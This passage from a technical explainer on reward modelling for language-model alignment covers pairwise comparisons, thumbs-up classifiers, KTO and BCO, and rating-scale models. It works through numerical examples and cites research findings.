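The test can fail even without a loop. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that it generally fails when annotators attend more closely to some pairs than to others. For example, if three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators compare the best and worst less carefully, the log-odds for that pair might shrink from 2 to 1. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so no rewards fit all three pairs exactly, even though the order of the responses is clear.

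The frequency of loops in human preference data is uncertain. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured loops in the judgements of AI models that compared long answers to questions, and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates matter to teams that replace human comparisons with AI ones, but people may be more or less consistent than the models.

To represent loops, a developer can train a model that reads both responses and predicts the winner. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons needed to rank K responses this way grows with K². The model also doesn't score responses individually, so PPO can't use it directly. Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example of the three readers, that policy gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

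### The shape of the noise

The logistic function assumes that human judgments are inconsistent in a particular way. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the function by treating a response's perceived quality as its reward plus a random error. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed errors give the older Thurstone model instead.

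The Bradley-Terry model does not account for annotators who sometimes click without reading. With a reward difference of 5, it predicts that the better response will win 99.3% of the time. If annotators choose at random in 10% of cases, the better response wins only 94.4% of the time, and the fitted difference shrinks to 2.8. A true difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.89. Careless clicks compress large differences much more than small ones, which distorts the sizes that PPO relies on. The usual fix is to include random choices in the model, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 by assuming that people answered at random 10% of the time.

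*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the logistic form isn't essential, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The correct order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but PPO also responds to the size of the differences in reward.

### Annotators who disagree

If 60% of annotators firmly prefer response A and 40% firmly prefer B, the fitted reward margin between them is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A single annotator with a weak preference for A would produce the same margin. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) warn that modelling a varied population as one annotator can produce a badly tuned policy.

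Disagreement among annotators can change which response gets the highest reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that the best-fitting rewards rank responses as a Borda count does, here by the average share of comparisons each response wins. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and every pair appears equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward even though most annotators put A first. Without C in the data, A would have received the highest reward. Reweighting the comparisons in the loss can restore the majority's order, but the resulting ranking still doesn't reflect the preferences of the other 40%.

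A mixture model instead learns a separate set of rewards for each group of annotators. Pairwise comparisons may not hold enough information for this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses. Fang and colleagues describe an exception, in which two groups are almost always identifiable from comparisons if the data cover every pair among at least five items. Most preference data have only two responses per prompt, so recording who made each judgement is more practical. PPO still needs a single reward for each response, so the developer has to decide how much each group counts.

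### Why developers still use comparisons

Most of these problems are easy to fix. Developers can drop ties, soften labels and stop after one pass without changing the rest of the pipeline. Only loops and deep disagreement require something other than a single reward per response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of comparisons to their simplicity and natural fit with probabilistic models of choice. Comparisons also avoid the differences in strictness that affect ratings.

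However, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to recognise crude faults but not subtle falsehoods. Once the margin on an easy pair reaches 3, the pair's gradient is only 0.05, so further training on it adds little.

The main drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they require a second response to the same prompt. Developers can pay annotators to read both responses, but ordinary chats rarely include a second one.

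## Thumbs up and thumbs down

To turn thumbs, which need only one response, into a reward, a developer can train a classifier, a model that predicts which of two labels a response will get. If s is the classifier's score for a response and σ(s) is the predicted probability of a thumbs up, the loss for that response is

loss = −log σ(s) after a thumbs up

loss = −log σ(−s) after a thumbs down

This loss is called binary cross-entropy. It resembles the loss for a comparison, but with the second response's reward fixed at zero. As with comparisons, the upward and downward pushes on the reward from opposite labels cancel when the predicted probability of a thumbs up equals the actual share of thumbs up.

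### Log-odds and probabilities

The score s is the log-odds of a thumbs up. Under one assumption, it equals a Bradley-Terry reward apart from an offset. Suppose that readers give a thumbs up whenever a response seems better than some threshold t, and that how good it seems is its reward r plus a random error with a logistic distribution. Then

P(thumbs up) = σ(r − t)

so s = r − t, and the threshold cancels when two responses face the same one. If 90% of readers would approve of egg recipe A and 80% would approve of B, the odds are 9 and 4. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A wins 9 / (9 + 4), or 69%, of comparisons.

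Probabilities don't have this property. With β at 1 and log-odds as the reward, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probabilities of A and B by 9 and 4. If the rewards are instead the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the multipliers are e^0.9 and e^0.8, or about 2.46 and 2.23, so the policy barely favours A.

Probabilities also compress differences near 0 and 1. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked AI models whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its rating. Most of the ratings were close to 0 or 1. Log-odds spread such values out, but they also magnify overconfidence. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 91%.

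Real readers have different thresholds. If half have a threshold of −2 and half a threshold of 2, a response with a reward of 0 gets a thumbs up 50% of the time and one with a reward of 1 gets it 61% of the time. Their log-odds differ by 0.45, instead of by 1 as they would with a shared threshold. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) similarly connects labels to rewards by treating a positive label as a win against a randomly chosen competitor, and proves that the log-odds are at least the reward minus a constant. The log-odds keep the responses in order, but this lower bound doesn't preserve the size of the differences.

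### When positive labels are rare

Han and colleagues trained Meta's heart classifier on a million messages and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough examples of them. This raised the overall odds of a heart from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. If the developer samples at random within each label, the odds for every response grow by the same factor, so every log-odds value grows by log 111, or about 4.7.

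Adding a constant of 4.7 to the log-odds makes no difference to the ideal policy if the reward is the log-odds, but it makes a large difference if the reward is the probability. For example, if two responses have true chances of 0.1% and 1%, a perfectly fitted classifier gives them 10% and 53% after the resampling. The gap between them grows from 0.9 to 43 percentage points, while the gap in log-odds stays at 2.3. A developer who uses the probability therefore changes the strength of the reward whenever the mix of training data changes, unless they correct for it.

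### Who reacts and who stays silent

Developers use the word "thumbs" for signals that measure different things. Some models predict whether a reaction is thumbs up or thumbs down, and are trained only on messages that received one. Others predict whether a message will receive a positive reaction at all. These are trained on all messages, and every message without a positive reaction counts as a negative, as in Meta's heart model. A paid annotator's good-or-bad label differs from both because the annotator has to judge every response in the sample.

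The choice can reverse which of two responses ranks higher. In an invented example, users react to response A 2% of the time and to response B 1% of the time.

| Per 10,000 views | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 120 | 90 |
| Thumbs down | 80 | 10 |
| No reaction | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| Thumbs up as a share of views | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Thumbs up as a share of reactions | 60% | 90% |

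A model that predicts whether a reader will react at all gives response A the higher log-odds, by 0.29. A model that predicts whether a reaction will be a thumbs up or a thumbs down gives response B the higher log-odds, by 1.79. PPO would favour A with the first model as the reward and B with the second. Annotators might prefer either response, since at least 98% of each response's readers left no opinion.

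How much does silence reveal? Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat a positive reaction as the product of two events: the user likes the response, and the user is inclined to react. If the first has probability p and the second has probability t, the chance that a silent user liked the response is

p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t)

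If a user has an 80% chance of liking a response, but only 2% of users who like a response click thumbs up, the chance that a user who stays silent liked it is 79.7%. Silence is then almost no evidence of dislike. If 90% of users who like a response click thumbs up, the chance falls to 29%. Both figures assume that users who dislike a response never click thumbs up. The method trains a second model to estimate the click rate and uses this kind of calculation to give each silent case a soft label instead of a zero.

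The researchers tested the correction on three datasets with known labels, from which they simulated reactions. On UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI responses with scores from GPT-4, a reward model that counted silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, while the corrected model explained 52%. When they used the reward models to train a small Qwen model, it scored 0.84 on a safety benchmark with the uncorrected reward and 0.93 with the corrected one.

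A correction this clean may not be possible with a real chatbot's logs. If users like a response 80% of the time and are inclined to react to it 10% of the time, it gets positive reactions in 8% of views. A response that users like 40% of the time and are inclined to react to 20% of the time also gets positive reactions in 8% of views. The log alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the method's estimates of the hidden groups are right.

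Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, met the same limit when estimating a system's overall quality from thumbs. They report that one deployed system had 34% positive feedback but an estimated true quality of 83%, because dissatisfied users were much more likely to react. In their simulations, the plain average of the thumbs was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they had outside knowledge of how often each kind of user responds. Without that knowledge, the corrected estimates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

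If dissatisfied users react more often than satisfied ones, the share of thumbs up is a poor estimate of quality, but the error may do no harm in PPO. When dissatisfied users are k times as likely to react, the log-odds of up against down fall by log k. A k of 9.5 would lower the log-odds by 2.25, enough to turn 83% thumbs up into 34%. If k is the same for every response to a prompt, all their rewards shift by the same amount and the differences between them stay the same. The reward becomes biased when the response itself changes who reacts, for example when a friendly closing line prompts more satisfied users to tap but has no effect on dissatisfied ones.

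### Labels without a second response

Even if every user reacted, a thumb might reflect something other than the response. Han and colleagues point out that a label at the end of a long conversation may reflect the user's own messages or the chatbot's earlier answers. Some users also approve of nearly everything. These influences mostly cancel in a comparison, because the same person judges two responses to the same prompt.

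An effect of the prompt alone would be another harmless offset, but a classifier can wrongly attribute it to the response. Suppose programmers rate more strictly than people who ask for poems, and the chatbot writes longer answers for programmers. Long answers will then get fewer thumbs up even if nobody minds the length. A classifier that learns to penalise length will also penalise long poems, and PPO will train the chatbot to write shorter ones.

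Meta tested how much is lost without pairs. The researchers took Anthropic's Helpful dataset, in which people had chosen the better of two responses, and trained three reward models:

- one on the pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss
- one on the same pairs, with cross-entropy on each response separately
- one on a single response from each pair, picked at random and labelled 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, also with cross-entropy

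The Bradley-Terry model picked the winner in new pairs most often. The model trained on single responses was about 3% less accurate, but the gap became marginal above 100,000 training samples.

This result makes real thumbs look more reliable than they are, because the labels came from direct comparisons. Each label recorded whether a response beat another answer to the same prompt, so strict and lenient annotators alike produced equal numbers of ones and zeros. Picking one response at random from each pair also made both labels equally likely for every prompt, so learning which prompts tend to get answers people like would not help a classifier. The labels also didn't depend on users choosing to react. The test shows that a classifier can learn to rank responses without seeing them side by side, but it leaves out the differences between prompts and users that make real thumbs hard to interpret.

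*WildReward* (2026) argues that a classifier of satisfied and dissatisfied users can't serve as a reward model because it doesn't capture how responses rank. That is true if the classifier outputs only yes or no, but given Meta's result, it is too strong a claim about log-odds. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* also supports classifiers as an alternative, based on more than 12,000 training runs on two datasets. Those runs used preference annotations too, so they don't show whether the finding holds for thumbs from users.

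### KTO

Some methods train the policy on binary labels directly, without a reward model or PPO. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced for comparisons. DPO uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If a policy p is ideal for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β · log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β · log Z

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. DPO puts this expression into the loss for comparisons, where the term with Z cancels because both responses have the same prompt. With a single response that got a thumbs up, that term remains, and Z can't be computed because it is a sum over all possible responses.

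In *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a reference point z takes its place. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each response, KTO computes

m = β · ( log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) − z )

and training maximises the average of

λ_D · σ(m) for a thumbs up

λ_U · σ(−m) for a thumbs down

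where λ_D and λ_U are weights for desirable and undesirable responses. The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model, which is the average of log(p/p₀) over the policy's own responses. In the egg example, once A's probability has risen from 20% to 30%, the log ratios for A and B are 0.41 and −0.13, and their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.03. With β at 1, a thumbs up on A has a value of σ(0.38), or 0.59. If the policy makes a response more likely through a crude change that moves it far from the starting model in general, z rises too and cancels the gain.

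Sampling new responses to measure z would be slow. KTO instead matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, and all the prompts in the batch share it, so it can't correct for each prompt's own Z.

KTO also handles surprising labels differently from cross-entropy. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes m up after a thumbs up, with λ_D = 1.

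| m | Cross-entropy | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In KTO, a thumbs up has almost no effect if training has made the response much less likely. This protects the policy from mistaken taps, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it can also prevent the policy from learning from hard but correct examples.

Cross-entropy and KTO also differ in how they handle mixed labels. If 60% of a response's thumbs are up, cross-entropy settles at log-odds of 0.41. Under KTO with equal weights, the upward and downward pushes have a ratio of 60 to 40 at every value of m, so they never balance. The response's probability keeps rising, though ever more slowly, as it would with 95% thumbs up. KTO therefore follows the majority but loses part of the information about how large it was.

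The weights determine what share of a response's ratings must be thumbs up for KTO to make that response more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the thumbs up between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the thumbs down. If the data has ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, each thumbs up would get a weight λ_D between 10 and 15, and each thumbs down a weight λ_U of 1. With λ_D at 10, KTO makes a response more likely if more than one in eleven of its ratings is a thumbs up, which is the average share in such data. For a task such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the thumbs down more total weight instead.

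In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it used only labels of good or bad for each response. The researchers made these labels by splitting each comparison into a desirable winner and an undesirable loser, so, like Meta's, they make thumbs look better than they are. But the researchers did test whether KTO needed both halves of a pair. A Mistral model trained with KTO on one response per prompt, with 72% less data, beat reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO on full pairs. The margin of error was almost 4 points, so this shows that KTO kept up with DPO, not that it was better. A Llama model trained with KTO also outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised λ_D to compensate.

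The same study also tested a much cruder method, which gave preferred responses a reward of +1 and rejected ones −1, then trained on them with a variant of PPO that never samples new responses. Surprisingly, it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, a 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

### BCO

KTO came with an explanation from psychology. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, gave a mathematical reason why binary labels can replace comparisons. Their method, BCO, trains the policy as a classifier whose score is the implicit reward. Let a be the reward of a chosen response and b the reward of a rejected one. The two losses are

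comparison: −log σ(a − b) = log( 1 + e^(b−a) )

cross-entropy: −log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log( 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b )

The last two terms are always positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the comparison loss. If training makes the cross-entropy small, the comparison loss must be small too. The comparison loss, written in terms of implicit rewards, is exactly DPO's loss.

The bound can be very loose. For egg rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the comparison loss is 0.31 and the cross-entropy is 1.18. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the comparison loss at 0.31 but raises the cross-entropy to 10.5, because the classifier now assigns a high probability of a thumbs up to both responses. BCO therefore subtracts a shift δ from every reward. Jung and colleagues prove that the extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between a and b, which lowers the cross-entropy to 0.95 in both cases.

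Real thumbs data contains no pair of responses a and b to the same prompt, so BCO uses a single midpoint for all prompts, halfway between the average reward of thumbs-up responses and that of thumbs-down responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a similar idea when a developer has a few comparisons and many unlabelled single responses. It learns a reward threshold from the comparisons, then labels each unlabelled response by whether its reward is above or below the threshold.

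The proof also assumes that thumbs up and thumbs down come from the same prompts. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most of its thumbs up will be for writing and most of its thumbs down for code. BCO trains a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, and multiplies the loss of each thumbs-down response by the predicted odds of a thumbs up. Suppose writing prompts have 80 thumbs up and 20 down, and coding prompts have 20 up and 80 down. The weights are 4 for writing and 0.25 for coding, so the weighted thumbs down total 80 for writing and 20 for coding, the same as the thumbs up. The prompt then no longer predicts the label. But coding failures also count for less, although coding is where the chatbot most needs to improve.

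Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs by counting UltraFeedback responses with the top helpfulness score as thumbs up and all others as thumbs down. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and measured how often it beat GPT-3.5. The model won 12.2% of the time when trained with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift added, and 16.2% with both the shift and the weights. KTO did not improve the same model on two of the three simulated datasets.

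The evidence on whether cross-entropy is better than KTO's loss is mixed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, which amounts to cross-entropy with KTO's reference point, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) instead supports cross-entropy, arguing that BCO trains stably because its gradients remain informative. The studies used different models, data and shifts, and neither KTO's nor BCO's original tests used real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

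Both teams also relied on GPT-4 to judge many of the results. That may hide some of the value of user feedback, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). The study had models revise responses with and without users' feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed more of the targeted problems, but AI judges often preferred the revision that left the problem in place. The study gave models the feedback as input instead of training them on thumbs, so it casts doubt on AI judges more than it supports KTO or BCO.

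### Labels from programs and annotators

A binary label is easier to trust when it doesn't depend on a user choosing to give it. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies KTO's loss to mathematics, with automatic right-or-wrong labels for each step of a solution and for the final answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the loss to code and gets its labels by running the programs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Automatic checks can cover every response, including those users wouldn't rate, but they can't determine whether an answer is tactful.

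Annotators can also say which quality a label refers to. In *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a team at Nvidia argues that KTO's "good" and "bad" labels are given for different, unknown reasons, such as correctness in one case and humour in another. The team took written reviews of about 40,000 pairs of responses and had an AI model extract yes-or-no judgements, such as "clarity: yes" or "accuracy of information: no". It kept a judgement only if every other annotator of the response had mentioned a similar quality, which reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three people agreed with the extracted judgement 88.9% of the time.

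The resulting reward models take a response and a stated quality, such as accuracy, and predict whether the response has that quality. They outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. One scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, the best result at the time, by picking the correct response from each pair. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, a "yes" for accuracy can also be interpreted without comparing the response to another.

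Wang and colleagues chose two labels to avoid the differences in strictness that affect ratings. They discarded the 13.8% of extracted judgements that were "partially", because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%.

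## Multi-point ratings

A scale with more than two steps allows judgements such as "partially", but the developer then has to decide how much each step is worth. If a reader rates three egg recipes 5, 4 and 3, regression treats the gap between the best and the middle recipe as equal to the gap between the middle and the worst. The ordered logit model assumes only the order of the ratings and estimates the distances between them from the data.

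### Regression

A regression reward model predicts the rating itself. If a person gives a response the rating y and the model's score is r, the loss is

loss = (r − y)²

Suppose a reader gives egg recipe A a 5 and the model predicts 4.2. The squared-error loss is 0.8², or 0.64, and its gradient pushes the predicted score up with a magnitude of 2 × 0.8, or 1.6. If the model had predicted 2, the magnitude would have been 6. When several people rate the same response, the gradients cancel out when the model predicts their average rating.

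PPO can use this score directly. With β at 1, each extra point multiplies a response's odds in the ideal policy by e, or about 2.7, whether the score rises from 1 to 2 or from 4 to 5. This equal weighting is a poor fit if raters use 1 for dangerous advice, 2 for useless advice, and 4 and 5 for good answers that differ only in polish.

### The ordered logit model

The ordered logit model treats the quality a rater perceives as the response's reward plus a random error with a logistic distribution. Cutpoints divide this quality scale into steps, and the rater reports the step in which the response falls. For a response with reward r,

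P(rating is k) = σ(c_k − r) − σ(c_(k−1) − r)

loss = −log P(the rating the person gave)

Here c_k is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1. The outermost boundaries are minus and plus infinity. The table gives an example in which recipe A has a reward of 1.5 and the four cutpoints are −2, −1, 0 and 2.

| Rating | Perceived quality | Probability | Loss | Push on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
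| 1 | below −2 | 3% | 3.53 | −0.97 |
| 2 | −2 to −1 | 5% | 3.07 | −0.89 |
| 3 | −1 to 0 | 11% | 2.24 | −0.74 |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 44% | 0.82 | −0.20 |
| 5 | above 2 | 38% | 0.97 | +0.62 |

The reader gave A a 5, so the loss is 0.97 and training raises the reward with a gradient of magnitude 0.62. No single rating can produce a gradient with magnitude above 1, so a careless rating of 1 does less damage than under squared error, where the gradient grows with the distance between the reward and the rating.

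Training can adjust the cutpoints along with the rewards. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) use this model for ratings in *MAVRL* and point out that the cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, since people rarely apply uniform thresholds. In the example, the midpoints of steps 2 and 3 are 1 apart, while those of steps 3 and 4 are 1.5 apart. With two steps, there is one cutpoint and the formula becomes the threshold model of thumbs.

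The model estimates the distances between ratings from the raters' inconsistency. If people often split between 2 and 3 on the same response but rarely between 3 and 5, the model makes step 3 narrow and step 4 wide. This works only if errors of judgement are equally large across the scale. If raters take more care over good answers than bad ones, the model will make the steps at the top of the scale too wide relative to those at the bottom.

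Unlike a regression score, the reward has no upper limit, so training keeps raising it for a response that always gets a 5, just as it does for one that wins all its comparisons. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) proposes a method between regression and this approach. It converts the model's scores into approximate ranks and minimises the squared error between those ranks and the ratings, so the loss depends mainly on the order of the scores.

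### Scores with a fixed meaning

On Nvidia's 0-to-4 scale, 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful, whereas a comparison doesn't show how good either response is. A developer with a regression model can keep every response that scores above 3, whatever its prompt, so Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of model for filtering training data. The ordered logit model can be used the same way if all prompts share one set of cutpoints. Adding a constant to every reward and cutpoint doesn't change its predictions, but the constant must be the same for all prompts, so rewards stay comparable across prompts.

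*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) states that a response with a regression score of 4 is better than a response to another prompt with a score of 2. This holds only if the raters use the scale in the same way.

### Strict and lenient raters

Suppose a strict rater would give recipe A a 4 and recipe B a 3, and a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient one only B, both recipes get a 4, and the ratings no longer show that both raters prefer A. Such errors average out over a large dataset when raters receive responses at random, but not when strict raters handle the medical prompts and lenient ones the recipes. A filter based on these ratings would then discard good medical answers and keep mediocre recipes.

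For HelpSteer2, Nvidia had at least three annotators rate both responses to each prompt, one after the other. It added two more annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, then kept the three ratings that agreed best. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first round to 0.79 in the final data, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Nvidia discarded about half of all annotations, including those of people who often disagreed with others, so part of the rise comes from removing disagreement. This filtering could also have removed raters who were strict but consistent.

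A developer can instead correct each rater's scale by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation:

z = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Correcting for each rater's strictness turns a strict rater's 4 and 3 into +1 and −1, and does the same to a lenient rater's 5 and 4. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this correction on 800 machine translations that students had rated from 1 to 5. It raised agreement between raters from 0.23 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other students, who compared the translations in pairs, reached 0.24.

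Centring each rater's scores removes the information in that rater's average. If one person received only bad answers and another only good ones, the average answer in each group gets a 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the information in the spread, as it does in GRPO, so one rater's small differences between recipes can count as much as another's large differences between medical answers. The scores also lose their fixed meaning, because a +1 no longer means "mostly helpful". The correction is therefore safest when every rater has rated many responses from the same pool.

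A gentler correction in the ordered logit model shifts all of a rater's cutpoints by the same amount. A strict rater's cutpoints move up, so the same response gets a lower rating, but the reward scale stays the same for all raters. To estimate the shift, the developer needs responses that several people have rated. This overlap between raters can be limited in large projects. HelpSteer2, for example, had about 1,000 annotators, and the same people seldom rated the same set of responses.

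### Raters who allow for difficulty

A rater might give a flawed proof of a hard theorem a 4 for effort and a correct egg recipe a 3 because anyone could have written it. Correcting for the rater's overall strictness doesn't help, because the rater's standard changes with the prompt.

Plain regression can cope if the reward model learns each prompt's shift exactly. If it can't, it may attribute the shift to a feature of the responses such as their length, as a thumbs classifier can. To avoid this, a developer can train on the difference between two ratings of responses to the same prompt:

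loss = ( (r_A − r_B) − (y_A − y_B) )²

Ratings of 5 and 4 then give the same target as ratings of 3 and 2, so the rater's allowance for difficulty cancels.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared plain regression with training on differences for ratings that contain an unknown shift for each prompt. They proved that training on differences removes the error the shift causes. For linear reward models, however, neither method is always better. If the responses to each prompt are very similar, their differences carry little information, but plain regression can still learn by comparing responses across prompts. In a simulation of this case, regression made better choices when there was no shift, and training on differences became better as the shift grew.

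The researchers also trained linear models on 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models instead of human ratings. When each prompt had at least 64 scored responses, models trained on differences picked better responses to new prompts than models trained with plain regression. At 512 responses per prompt, the gap between the chosen responses and the best available ones was 10% to 24% smaller than with plain regression. Datasets of human ratings rarely have that many responses per prompt. HelpSteer2, for example, has two.

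Training on the differences between ratings also discards their absolute level, which was the reason to collect ratings. A developer can keep the level by also training on each pair's average rating, but then the training signal again includes the allowance raters make for difficulty.

### When most ratings are high

In HelpSteer2, the average rating for coherence was 3.64 out of 4, so this rating did little to distinguish responses. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 80% of responses get a 5, 15% a 4 and 5% a 3. Two responses picked at random will have the same rating about two times in three.

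The choice of loss matters most near the top of the scale. If 90% of raters give one response a 5, 95% give another a 5, and the rest give 4s, the averages are 4.90 and 4.95, so the regression rewards differ by only about 0.05. In the ordered logit model, the odds of a 5 are 9 and 19, so the rewards differ by log(19/9), or about 0.75. With β at 1, that difference roughly doubles the better response's odds in the ideal policy, while a difference of 0.05 raises them by about 5%. But it takes hundreds of ratings to tell 90% from 95% reliably, unless the reward model can learn from similar responses.

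AI judges also rate generously. Girrbach and colleagues had twelve models rate the responses in 5,000 pairs one at a time, then compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in 42.5% of pairs and reversed GPT-4's order in 7.4%. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%, but reversals rose to 11.7%. The finer scale thus broke many ties in line with GPT-4's preferences but broke others the opposite way.

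### Predicting a distribution over ratings

A model can have the same most likely rating for two responses but different probabilities for the other ratings. Suppose it gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Both get an 8 if the developer takes the most likely rating, but the averages are 8.4 and 8.1. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, such averages usually helped AI judges pick the better response of a pair.

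*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* applies the same idea to a reward model. The model starts as an ordinary language model, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 serve as a distribution over quality levels. The reward is the average level:

r = Σ s · p(s)

The training data are comparisons, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response's level is higher than the rejected one's. For example, if A is equally likely to be a 7 or an 8, and B a 6 or a 7, A has a 75% chance of being higher and a 25% chance of tying with B at 7. In a test on several benchmarks, using the most likely level instead of the average lowered results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

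Comparisons alone don't determine what a score of 7 means, so the researchers added labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" and trained the model to score responses with those labels 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average accuracy at ranking responses rose only from 68.5% to 68.9% across three benchmarks.

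Taking the average also reintroduces regression's assumption that ratings are evenly spaced, and it hides disagreement. A response equally likely to be rated 1 or 9 gets the same reward as one certain to be rated 5. A developer who wants to avoid divisive answers can subtract a penalty for the distribution's spread from the reward.

### Several ratings, one reward

An overall rating doesn't record why a response is good. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, warn that a model trained on overall judgements can learn to prefer long but unhelpful responses. Their annotators therefore rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. HelpSteer2 uses the same five attributes, and its reward model predicts all five at once. To get a single reward for PPO, Nvidia added three of them together:

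reward = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence

A response with ratings of 4, 3 and 4 scores 6.8, and one with 3, 4 and 4 scores 6.95. Nvidia chose the weights behind these scores because they best distinguished better responses from worse ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. Losing a point of correctness lowers the total by 0.8, but gaining a point each in helpfulness and coherence raises it by 1.1. A developer who won't accept false answers, however well written, also needs to set a minimum score for correctness.

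An attribute's effect on the reward depends on how much its ratings vary as well as on its weight. Coherence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.65, so their weighted contribution to the reward typically varies by 0.29, compared with 1.02 for correctness. Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 in this dataset, so adding them comes close to counting one quality twice.

That overlap may explain why the extra attributes didn't improve accuracy. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained one regression model on helpfulness alone and another on all five attributes. The first scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the second 92.4, even though they had tuned the second model's attribute weights on RewardBench itself. The five-attribute model scored higher only in the category with the subtlest differences between chat responses, with 85.5 against 84.2. Training on helpfulness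 alone also means the developer doesn't have to choose weights. Separate attributes are still useful for seeing why a response scored badly.

### Reinforcement learning on ratings

White, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of multi-level ratings on robot control in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They showed people short clips of simulated robots and trained a reward model on the ratings. They set the boundaries between levels to match the share of clips the rater had placed in each level. If a person rated 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary went between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted scores. This method adapts to strict raters, but it adjusts the same way when the clips are simply bad.

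In one study, researchers trained a running robot using rating scales with two to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight, but each setting had only three runs. With simulated raters, more levels helped one robot and hurt another, so the best number probably depends on the task.

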